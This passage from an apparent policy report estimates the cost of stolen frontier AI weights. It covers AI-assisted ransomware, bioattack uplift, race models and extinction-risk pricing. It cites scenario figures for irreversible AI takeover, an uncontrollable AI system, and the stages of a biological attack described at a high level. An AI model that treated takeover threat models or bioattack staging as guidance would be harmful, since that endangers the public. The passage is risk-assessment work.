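Even the baseline of 200 attempts depends heavily on judgement. Murray and colleagues estimated 150 from how much work a group could do, 350 from past successes, and 400 from how often a group would need a ransom to stay motivated. They settled on 200, with a plausible range of 75 to 500, which gives a yearly loss of $38 million to $256 million.

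Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 approached, estimated how the numbers in the scenario would change if criminals had an AI model that could complete a given hacking task. They did this for a series of increasingly difficult tasks. Each time, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. After discussing one another's reasons in an online workshop, they estimated again. A computer then drew thousands of combinations from their answers to produce a range for the total loss.

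The experts agreed fairly well about probabilities but much less about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. They disagreed more about quantities as the tasks got harder, which suggests that the theft of a frontier model would be especially hard to value, because the model could do the hardest tasks. One expert gave the same answers for easy and hard tasks, and another gave a figure only a third as large as the baseline without AI.

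The process took so much of the experts' time that they covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues asked a language model to answer as five imaginary experts. When they also tried this on the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the real experts', and the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The AI models of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The expected loss fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

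Their baseline is still a useful check on the larger estimate. Anterola and colleagues put the yearly loss from ransomware against small businesses at $55 billion, more than 500 times as much as the SaferAI scenario. The average loss per attempt is $110,000 in the Anterola model and about $51,000 in the SaferAI one, so nearly all the difference comes from the number of attempts, which is 500,000 in the first and 2,000 in the second. Some of that gap is deliberate, since the SaferAI scenario covers only one type of criminal and one method of entry. But nobody has a reliable count of failed attacks, and a tenfold error in the number of attempts changes the price by the same factor.

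An estimate built from scenarios can also include attacks that the world total barely reflects. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from July 2026, considers worms that destroy data as they spread by themselves from computer to computer. The hard part of making one is finding a flaw in widely used software that lets the worm take control without a user clicking anything. If AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to do this, the added damage would plausibly be billions of dollars a year. The high estimate of the damage from WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, is about $10 billion. An analyst could add an estimate for worms to the cost of a leak, but only while open-weight models cannot find such flaws.

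### Biological misuse

For a biological attack, $h$ consists mostly of deaths, which are converted to money using the value of a statistical life. An attack that killed 1,000 people would count as $14.2 billion of harm at the American value and about £2.3 billion at HSE's. Anterola and colleagues use the same formula as for computer crime but measure the harm in casualties, because converting casualties to money would add another number for people to dispute.

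They then decline to put figures on the number of attempts, the casualties or the overall chance of success. In computer crime, breach reports and simulated attacks can show that an estimate is wrong. Sophisticated biological attacks have succeeded so rarely in modern times that the observed rate is effectively zero, so nobody can test experts' opinions about hypothetical attackers against a record. There is also no biological counterpart to simulated network attacks that covers every stage and that different laboratories can repeat.

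Anterola and colleagues treat the chance that a biological attack succeeds as the product of the chances at each stage: planning the attack, obtaining the materials, possibly making the organism more dangerous, preparing it for use, releasing it and avoiding being caught. AI helps most with the stages that depend on information, while those that need materials or laboratory skill remain difficult. Anterola and colleagues infer that AI may not raise the real risk very much until it helps with those stages too.

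That inference is only partly reassuring, because AI can add a large expected harm even if the chance of success stays small. Suppose that an attacker has a 20% chance of getting the planning right and a 1% chance of getting through everything else, so the overall chance is 0.2%. If AI raises the first figure to 80%, the overall chance is still only 0.8%. But if success would kill 100,000 people, the expected deaths from each attempt rise from 200 to 800.

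The practical barriers may be weakening as well. An attacker with two independent ways to obtain a material, each with a 10% chance of working, has a 19% chance of obtaining it. Anterola and colleagues also cite work on laboratory robots, software that designs gene-editing experiments, and AI models that can guide users through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

Tests of how much AI helps with biological attacks have given mixed results. In 2024 RAND asked teams to plan attacks with and without the language models of the time, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. In Anthropic's later trials, people with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written laboratory protocols as people without it. The figure was 1.97 for Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results came without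 confidence intervals, so the differences between models may be due to chance. Someone with a better protocol would also still have much to do before carrying out a successful attack.

An analyst can start with forecasts. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but a model available in 2025 had already reached it.

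Raising the annual chance of an event that kills 100,000 people by 1.2 percentage points adds 1,200 expected deaths a year. Preventing that increase is worth about $17 billion a year at the American value of a statistical life, or about £2.7 billion at the British value. Each person's risk is tiny, so the ordinary method of pricing deaths still applies.

Deaths are only part of the cost of an epidemic. In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020), the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. Premature deaths accounted for $4.4 trillion, lost output for $7.6 trillion, and lasting illness and poorer mental health for the rest. If an engineered epidemic did the same damage, a rise of 1.2 percentage points in its yearly chance would have an expected cost of $192 billion a year. An epidemic that only just passed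 100,000 deaths might cost far less, so the $17 billion and $192 billion figures are for epidemics of different sizes, and the experts' forecast does not show which is more likely.

Neither figure is the cost of a theft, because much of the added risk may come from models that anyone can already use. The same experts thought the risk would fall from 1.5% to 0.4% if developers both kept such models closed and protected them well, and synthetic DNA companies had to screen their orders. A leak would undo only the first measure, and only for one model, so it should add less than 1.1 percentage points to the risk.

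If a leaked model accounts for a tenth of the 1.2-point increase and the copy is useful for seven months, the leak would cause 70 expected deaths, worth about $1 billion at the American value or £158 million at the British one. If the epidemic cost $16 trillion, the expected cost of the leak would be about $11 billion. These amounts are smaller than the $21 billion estimated for computer crime after the leak of a staff-only model, but the estimate based on a $16 trillion epidemic would slightly exceed it if the leak accounted for a fifth of the increase.

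The one-tenth figure is invented, and it is the number an analyst most needs. Researchers could ask biosecurity experts how much the yearly chance of a deadly epidemic would rise if a model's weights became public, given the open-weight models and DNA screening that already exist. FAR.AI is leading a European consortium on how to estimate such risks, and SaferAI is in charge of the risk modelling.

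## Pricing a lost lead and a faster race

A rival state or company that steals model weights can do harm even if nobody uses the copy for fraud or to build a weapon. The rival's gain in capability is a strategic loss for the developer's country, and the developer may respond by moving faster and taking less care. These two harms need separate prices because either can happen without the other.

### How a theft causes each harm

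A strategic loss begins when the rival gets a model it could not yet have built itself. It can use the model for weapons, intelligence or its own AI research. If that shifts the balance of power far enough, the rival may win a war or a concession that it would not otherwise have won. People are harmed only at this last step, and the whole sequence can happen without the leading developer learning of the theft.

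A faster race starts when the leader learns or suspects that the rival has caught up. The leader may then cut back on testing and safety work. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on AI competition between the United States and China, adds that governments may hold back safety rules for fear of falling behind. Anthropic would gain commercially from the tighter chip controls it recommends, but the mechanism is plausible regardless.

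Both harms depend on how long the lead stays shorter. A stolen copy of today's model lets the rival match the leader only until the leader builds its next model, unless the copy also helps the rival build its own next model sooner. I therefore count a theft as shortening the lead by a month if the rival reaches each later model a month earlier than it otherwise would. This is different from the useful life of a stolen copy, which I earlier took to be seven months, because a thief that lacks the chips to train anything new could use the copy for that long and barely shorten the lead.

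### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how a shorter lead could make competitors less careful. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

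Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between them. At $e = 0$, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at $e = 1$, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap, $\Delta$, between the best two. Suppose the leader chooses safety $s$. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects $s(1 - e)$. The leader can therefore add safety until overtaking becomes worthwhile for the second team, which happens when

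$$s - \Delta = s(1 - e), \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

With a gap of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If a theft halves the gap, safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster triples.

That assumes the leader knows about the theft. We can use Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs to work out what happens if the theft is secret, a case they don't consider. The leader still believes the gap is 0.4 and keeps its safety at 0.8. The thief can now win with any safety below 0.6, and it prefers winning, because winning is worth almost 0.6 to it and standing aside is worth only 0.4.

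| | Who wins | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Leader | 0.8 | 20% |
| Theft the leader knows about | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| Secret theft | Thief | Just under 0.6 | Just over 40% |

In this example, the known theft is worse for the world, while the secret one causes the leader to lose the race. An analyst who assumes that every theft produces both a large strategic loss and a large acceleration will often overestimate the harm.

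In the model, information can raise the risk of disaster even when nobody's capability changes. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capability, including its own. It rises to 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its safety. A thief learns a good deal about the leader, but the model doesn't cover cases where only one side learns something.

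### What the model assumes

The gap in the model is a number without units, so it can't be converted into months or dollars. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes that the first powerful AI settles the race, that each team chooses its level of safety once, and that a disaster is equally bad for every competitor. A leader in the model always uses a longer lead to be more careful, because no other use of the lead has any value. A real company might use the time to release more products or to get further ahead.

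Later models drop some of these assumptions and reach different answers. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other, and find that rivals can sometimes restrain themselves without a government forcing them to. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead presents a model in which players race however large a shared catastrophe would be, because the catastrophe cancels out when each player compares moving first with waiting. If that is right, leaders never spend their lead on safety, and losing some of it does not change the risk.

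In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. A theft might therefore make the thief more careful, since it is no longer so far behind, and the leader less careful. A game played by volunteers is weak evidence about governments, but it shows a gap in the 2013 model, where only the winner's safety matters.

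A theft can also bring a new competitor into the race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's illustrative scenario, two laboratories spend 11% of their computing power on making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three laboratories, the share of computing power rises to 50% and the chance of catastrophe to 75%. An analyst should consider this added risk when the thief could not otherwise have competed, though such a thief would need a great many chips to stay in the race.

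### Paying to win the month back

One way to price a month of lead is to estimate what the leader would have to spend to restore it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite research estimating that the cost of frontier AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, or about 6% to 11% a month. A developer whose current training run costs $1 billion (an invented figure) would therefore have to spend an extra $60 million to $110 million to train next month's model now.

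This is probably too low, because the pace of research grows more slowly than spending. In Gan's scenario, quadrupling the computing power for research doubles the pace. A laboratory that uses half its computing power for research takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. By Gan's formula, it would need to use about 60%, a fifth more than before, to get there a month sooner. If the laboratory's computing over the whole period costs $20 billion, which is also an invented figure, gaining that month costs about $2 billion.

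Engineers and accountants can check replacement cost, but it measures the price of undoing the loss, not the loss itself. If the leader wouldn't pay $2 billion to win the month back, the month was worth less than that to it. The loss could be far larger than $2 billion if the chips or researchers needed to regain the month do not exist.

Replacement cost is also incomplete as a price for a safety test, because the leader restores its lead by moving faster, which raises the risk of an accident. An analyst who uses replacement cost has to add that extra risk separately.

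### Chip sales lost to export controls

Governments have given up money to keep a lead, and the amount provides a second way to estimate what the lead is worth. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, partly to slow Chinese AI development. If a government gives up sales worth $X$ to gain a month of lead, it presumably values the month at $X$ or more.

The latest figures are hard to use this way. In January 2026 the United States began considering licences to sell the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to approved Chinese customers, and charged a 25% tariff on chips sold under the arrangement. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. *Nvidia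 halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that the company also left such sales out of its forecast.

China may well be responsible for the halt, since it has restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval. Sales lost for that reason are evidence of what China will give up for self-reliance. Washington licensed the sales, apparently because it thought they were worth at least as much as the lead it would lose.

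An older figure is a cleaner measure of what American controls cost. In May 2025 Nvidia told investors that new restrictions on the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, would cost it about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. The lost profit would be smaller. At the gross margin of about 75% that Nvidia reported for its latest quarter, $8 billion of sales would bring in roughly $6 billion after production costs, and $2.4 billion would bring in $1.8 billion.

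The two quarterly profits come to $24 billion and $7.2 billion a year. If controls keep China three months further behind than it would otherwise be, each month of lead, kept for a year, costs $8 billion or $2.4 billion. The three months is an invented figure, and it affects the price as much as the sales figures do. If the controls added six months instead, both prices would halve. Anthropic thinks that tighter chip controls, together with action against distillation, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it does not separate the effect of the chip controls.

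The method also assumes that officials had a single aim, but they may have wanted to keep chips out of Chinese weapons or to have something to trade in negotiations. Nvidia may recover some of the loss by selling to other customers, and the company bears most of the loss while the government makes the decision. The $2.4 billion is only about 2% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue for the quarter, so the government's willingness to accept that loss doesn't show how much more it would have accepted.

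The order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 is even less useful for pricing a national lead. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the order's stated motive as cyber risk, so Anthropic's lost sales cannot be treated as a payment for that lead.

### Catastrophe risk per month

The third method prices the faster race directly. Write $r$ for the reduction in the chance of catastrophe if the leader spends one more month on safety, $u$ for the chance that it would really have spent the month that way, and $L$ for the loss from a catastrophe. The expected harm from losing a month of lead is then

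$$u \times r \times L.$$

Most of the published figures for $r$ come from illustrative scenarios. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, gives an example in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and regulation that used the American lead would cut this to about 40%. The group thinks that if American developers halted, China would need about a year to catch up, which is longer than the present lead because much Chinese progress depends on American models and techniques. Dividing the 35-point reduction by 12 months gives about 2.9 percentage points a month.

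Gan uses a full model to calculate the value of an extra month. Slower development gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also leaves dangerous systems in use for longer. The cumulative hazard, $H$, is the sum of the monthly risks, and the chance of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. When three laboratories race, an extra month lowers $H$ by 0.083. If the chance of catastrophe is 75%, this lowers it by about 2 percentage points.

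The two results are close partly because Gan took the 75% and 40% from the AI Futures Project's example. Both calculate the same scenario in different ways, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

Another set of figures gives a much lower value. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes one plan in which a leading company has two to nine months for safety work, and another in which the US government secures one to three years. A table on Charbel Raphael's forum page puts the risk of AI takeover at 20% under the company's plan and 13% under the government's. The risks differ by 7 percentage points and the midpoints of the two time ranges by 18.5 months, which works out to about 0.4 points a month. Even that may overstate the effect of time alone, because the government's plan also involves more political support.

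The value of a month of lead also varies within a single scenario. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the hazard at full speed falls in the last three months of an 18-month period, so a month of lead is worth most if the leader still has it then. Losing a month in 2026 and regaining it in 2027 may not change the risk. The gains from delay are also limited. According to Rodriguez and Cox, one estimate of the chance of total catastrophe is still roughly 15% under the AI Futures Project's plan for a long international slowdown.

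If $r$ is 2 percentage points and the loss is a placeholder $10 trillion, a month that the leader is certain to spend on safety is worth $200 billion. If $u$, the chance that the leader would spend it that way, is only 10%, losing the month costs $20 billion. Nobody has measured $u$, and it may be the most important number in the formula. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) similarly argues that extra time has value only if safety research turns it into protection.

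The table applies each price to a theft that shortens the lead by two months and to the control that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%.

| Method | Price of a month | Yearly benefit of the control | What the price leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | $2 billion | $160 million | Losses that money can't undo; added accident risk |
| Chip profits given up | $2.4 billion to $8 billion | $192 million to $640 million | Other motives; anything the government would have paid beyond this |
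| Catastrophe risk | $20 billion | $1.6 billion | Shifts in power that cause no catastrophe; benefits of faster AI |

The replacement cost and the chip profits are two ways to price the same strategic loss, so adding them would count it twice. Either one can be added to the catastrophe figure if the catastrophe is an accident. All three figures rest on invented inputs. Lowering $r$ to 0.4 points would reduce the catastrophe figure to $320 million, which is within the range for chip profits.

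### Soviet atomic espionage

The closest historical case is the Soviet theft of American nuclear secrets in the 1940s. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and their first bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American design. Historians have since had access to Soviet archives and the memories of people who worked on the project, so if anyone can estimate the value of a lost lead, it should be possible in this case.

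Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb programme differ. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put it at 18 months or more. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) suggests that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, a saving of roughly two to three years. Other historians think the saving was smaller, because the bomb required uranium, which was scarce, and because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the programme, used the stolen material largely to check Soviet scientists' work.

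Forecasts made at the time would have given a larger figure. Shortly before the Soviet test, the CIA thought the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Someone who measured the lost lead against that forecast would have attributed almost four years of it to spying, when some of that gap was the CIA's error. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, because what looks like sudden progress by a rival may be due to theft or to a poor estimate of how far behind it was.

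The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion over roughly three years, or $55 million a month. If we accept that the lost lead was 18 months, replacing it would have cost about $1 billion in the money of the time. That figure gives some idea of the scale of the American effort, but almost no idea of the harm from a Soviet bomb arriving early.

To price the harm, we would need to know what the Soviet Union did because it had the bomb sooner. When Judge Irving Kaufman sentenced Julius and Ethel Rosenberg to death for atomic espionage in 1951, he blamed their crime for the Korean War. About 36,600 Americans died in that war. At the current American value of a statistical life, those deaths come to about $520 billion, and including Korean and Chinese deaths would make the total far larger. But Stalin had other reasons to approve the invasion, including the Communist victory in China and the withdrawal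 of American troops from South Korea. If the war would have happened anyway, its deaths should not be counted as harm from the espionage.

Theodore Hall, another physicist who passed secrets from Los Alamos, later said he had feared what an American monopoly on the bomb might lead to. Someone who shares that view could credit the espionage with preventing a nuclear war. Others would answer that it gave Stalin the bomb early and emboldened him. Better archives can narrow the estimate of how many months the espionage saved the Soviet program, but they can't show what would have happened if the monopoly had lasted longer, so there is no agreed money value.

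### Can a shorter lead be safer?

A modern version of Hall's argument is that if a shorter lead makes the world safer, the harm from losing a month of lead is negative, so preventing the theft does damage.

People who value a lead reply that it gives a careful developer time to stop. AI Futures Project argues that American developers could slow down for a while without losing to China, and speed up again if China came close. A developer with a rival close behind cannot do this, even if it has just found a dangerous fault in its model. The argument is strongest when the leader has a definite plan for using the time and somebody can enforce it. It also depends on security, because if the leader guards its weights badly, its rival may steal each new model almost at once.

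The case for parity starts with the lagging competitor's incentives. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that research. A disaster ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, the firms simply race. If it is high enough, they can settle into a pattern where a lagging firm races until it draws level, and then both pause to let safety research catch up.

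This supports parity less than it seems to. In the model, risk depends on the more capable firm, so a lagging firm adds none while it catches up. A firm with a lead may also choose to pause. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time. A government that keeps a stolen AI model secret creates that problem.

In Gan's model, if every laboratory immediately published its discoveries about capability, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk that its own research added. In the baseline scenario, this would cut the share of computing power spent on research from 50% to 0.06%, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. A developer that expected rivals to steal every advance would likewise have less to gain from being first. But one theft is far from complete and immediate sharing, and the model leaves out foreign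 rivals, who are the main concern here.

A different argument is that concentrated power is the greater danger. Rulers have usually needed soldiers, officials and police who could refuse their orders. Anthropic warns that powerful AI could remove this limit on authoritarian governments. The same reasoning applies to any government or company that gets far enough ahead, including an American one, and a second holder of the technology would be some check on the leader's power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) identifies a key issue as whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. If so, the months just before that point would matter far more than the others, and an average price per month would be badly misleading.

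In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to AI dominance would provoke its rivals into sabotage, from cyberattacks on its training runs to strikes on its data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. On this view, a very long lead is dangerous to the country that holds it, and a rival that had stolen a comparable model might have less reason to attack. But they also want the United States to stay competitive and to keep model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. Their argument makes the value of a theft by a great power uncertain, but gives no reason to welcome a theft by anyone else.

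To include these effects in the price, write $S$ for the strategic loss per month of lead and $m$ for the amount by which losing the month reduces the chance of a war or a seizure of power. If such an event would do as much damage as an AI accident, the harm from losing the month is

$$S + (u r - m)L.$$

With $S$ at $2 billion and the earlier figures for the rest, the harm is $22 billion when $m$ is zero. It falls to zero when $m$ reaches 0.22 percentage points, and at 0.25 points it is minus $3 billion. Nobody can estimate the chance of a war over AI to within a quarter of a percentage point, so the calculation can't show whether the harm is positive or negative. The term $r$ could also be negative by itself. In Gan's model, if safety researchers learn nothing during a delay, the extra month only prolongs exposure to dangerous systems.

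Under the gross disproportion test, a developer that refuses to pay to prevent a theft has to justify its refusal, and it could not use these models to argue that the theft would make the world safer. The benefits in the models arise when rivals can see each other's progress or share their discoveries fully, whereas a thief usually hides what it has taken and shares nothing in return. The copy can also leak from the thief to criminals. A regulator could reasonably set its lowest estimate for the lost lead at zero, and refuse to let a speculative gain from parity offset the harm from misuse.

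## Handling catastrophic outcomes that dominate the sum

A stolen model could contribute to a disaster that kills everyone, such as an engineered pandemic or the release of an AI system that nobody can control. The chance is small and unknown, but the loss is so large that it can outweigh every other item in the valuation.

Suppose that the control that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1% also lowers the yearly chance of human extinction by one in a million. It would do so if each theft added a 1-in-40,000 chance. With 8 billion people and a value of $10 million per life, the benefit is

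$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 8 \text{ billion} \times \$10 \text{ million} = \$80 \text{ billion a year}.$$

With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to $800 billion a year. If the control instead lowers the chance by one in a billion, the benefit is $80 million and the limit is $800 million. The developer must therefore buy a $1 billion control under the first guess but may refuse it under the second, and no evidence can show which guess is better. Under the first guess, the rest of the valuation hardly matters, because the computer crime that the same control averts, at $113 million to $185 million a year, is less than 1% of the total.

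### Why the price of a life does not scale up

The $80 billion is less absurd than it looks, because it comes to $10 per person, and economists base the value of a statistical life on trades like paying $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. But the same price per unit of risk doesn't work for larger risks. At a 1% risk, the same multiplication gives $800 trillion, or more than six years of world output. At certainty, it gives $80 quadrillion, or more than 600 years of output.

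Someone with wealth $W$ who faces a probability of death $p$ can pay at most $W$ to eliminate it, so the value per life implied by that payment cannot exceed $W/p$. For a person with $500,000 and a 1-in-100,000 risk, this limit is $50 billion, which is too high to matter. At a 5% risk it falls to $10 million, and at a 50% risk to $1 million.

Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, call the value of a statistical life a "local measure" because it is the rate at which people trade money for a small change in their chance of survival. They say that people might pay much more than this value to avoid certain death. But they also cite a study of American health spending that put the value at about $8.4 million and the most people would pay to avoid certain death at $447,000. Higher risk does raise the value in one way, because people who will probably die anyway have less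 use for their money and so give up more of it for each small cut in risk, but they cannot pay more than they own.

Lawyers faced the same problem when critics of particle accelerators feared that an experiment might destroy the Earth. The American judge Richard Posner had valued each life at only $50,000 for such remote risks, because the amount people will pay to avoid a risk does not fall in proportion to its probability. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) objects that a life is worth the same however likely its loss, and multiplies $5 million by six billion people to get $30 quadrillion. Posner's value would give $300 trillion, a hundredth as much. A tiny probability is a poor reason to lower the value of a life, since the standard method of valuing lives works best on small risks. But $30 quadrillion is also a poor price for the certain loss of everyone, because humanity could never pay it.

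Martin and Pindyck offer a consistent way to scale up. They convert each death into the fall in consumption that would reduce welfare by the same amount. The conversion depends on risk aversion, which measures how much more a dollar matters to people as they get poorer. With a risk aversion of 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them. If a life is worth $v$ times a person's lifetime consumption and a disaster kills a share $k$ of the population, the equivalent fall in everyone's consumption is

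$$1 - \frac{1}{1 + vk}.$$

Martin and Pindyck take $v = 7$ as a typical estimate. The table compares their conversion with simple multiplication.

| Share of people killed | Simple multiplication, as a share of everyone's lifetime consumption | Equivalent fall in everyone's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 35% | 26% |
| 10% | 70% | 41% |
| 50% | 350% | 78% |
| 100% | 700% | 88% |

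Multiplying is nearly right for a disaster that kills 1% of people, but it gives a figure eight times too large for one that kills everyone.

### How much a society should spend on AI risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, avoids the impossible totals by asking what share of its income a society should give up. In the model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk that arrives about ten years from now. The best division satisfies

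$$\frac{s}{1-s} = e \times \delta \times V,$$

where $s$ is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, $e$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, $\delta$ is the risk that remains, and $V$ is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption. With 0.01 for $e$, 1% for $\delta$ and 180 for $V$, which Jones regards as low values, society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

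The full model gives much higher figures. In its baseline, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. That figure places no value on future generations. It rises to 29.5% if Jones counts as many future people as there are people today.

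Scaling up linearly can overstate how much to sacrifice to reduce risk. On the baseline assumptions, the figure is 40% of GDP in a simplified, linear version of the model, compared with 15.8% in the full model. The simplified version does not account for each further dollar of sacrifice hurting more than the last and removing less risk.

The result depends mostly on the size of the risk and on how well spending reduces it. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount to spend falls from 15.8% of GDP to nothing. Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1% in 65% of them. People who accept the model but choose different plausible inputs can therefore disagree about whether to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year or nothing.

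*The Economics of p(doom)* finds that a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate the risk of extinction by AI, even using the AI researcher Yann LeCun's low estimates of that risk. No real programme eliminates the risk completely.

Both models give a budget for a society's entire response to AI risk, not a price for a single theft. For a change in probability as small as one in a million, Jones's approach reduces to the usual monetary value of a life multiplied by the number of people, so the result still depends on a guessed probability.

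### The dismal theorem

An analyst also has to decide how unlikely a disaster can be and still count in the estimate. Suppose a theft has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a loss of $1 billion, a 1-in-1,000 chance of $10 billion, and so on, with the probability falling tenfold each time the loss grows tenfold. Each outcome adds $10 million to the expected loss, so the total depends on how many outcomes the analyst includes. If the probability falls only fivefold at each step, each outcome adds twice as much as the one before, and the last one adds more than all the others together. If it falls a hundredfold, the total never exceeds about $11 million, however many outcomes the analyst includes.

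A distribution is fat-tailed if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. All three lists are fat-tailed, but only the totals of the first two keep growing.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved that the expected loss from some risks has no finite value, a result economists call the dismal theorem. Analysts have to use limited data to estimate how widely outcomes can vary, and allowing for errors in that estimate makes the tail of the distribution fatter, even if the true distribution has a thin one. As a disaster pushes consumption towards zero, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit. Far enough into the tail, that value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of an extra dollar is infinite. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up nearly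 all its income to reduce such a risk slightly.

The problem remains with any finite amount of data. Climate scientists have temperature records, but researchers studying the theft of frontier weights have no confirmed case, so the first step applies even more strongly to them.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that fat tails alone do not produce the result. Either the tail must be very fat or people must be very averse to risk, and in both cases the harm from losing the last of one's consumption must be unlimited. Nordhaus considered this last assumption unrealistic. If it held, the world would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely it was to hit, but real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when prevention costs too much.

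Pindyck (2010) made a similar objection in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, using two distributions of global warming that both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 20°C is 0.0045% with the thin tail and 1.7% with the fat one. If an analyst assumes that the value of an extra dollar stops rising once consumption falls to some floor, its expected value is finite under both distributions. The table applies Pindyck's formulas to several floors, with a risk aversion of 2. Each figure is the expected value of an extra dollar after warming, relative to its value without warming.

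| Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 9% | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No floor | 13.0 | Infinite |

With the highest floor, the thin tail justifies more spending than the fat one, a possibility Pindyck had pointed out. But the fat-tail column also supports Weitzman's warning that removing the infinity leaves a large number that depends on a limit nobody knows how to set. Weitzman's own limit was something like the value of a statistical life for a whole civilisation. Setting that at 100 times a person's yearly consumption gives a floor of about 1%, and 1,000 times gives about 0.1%. In a later reply, Weitzman (2011) was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

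Nordhaus's most useful point for weight theft is that the theorem does not include policy. If no available policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, they do not affect the choice between policies. Likewise, if another developer's model would cause the same disaster a few months later, most of the $80 billion does not count as a benefit of a security control, although the delay may still be worth something.

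### Why catastrophes have to share a budget

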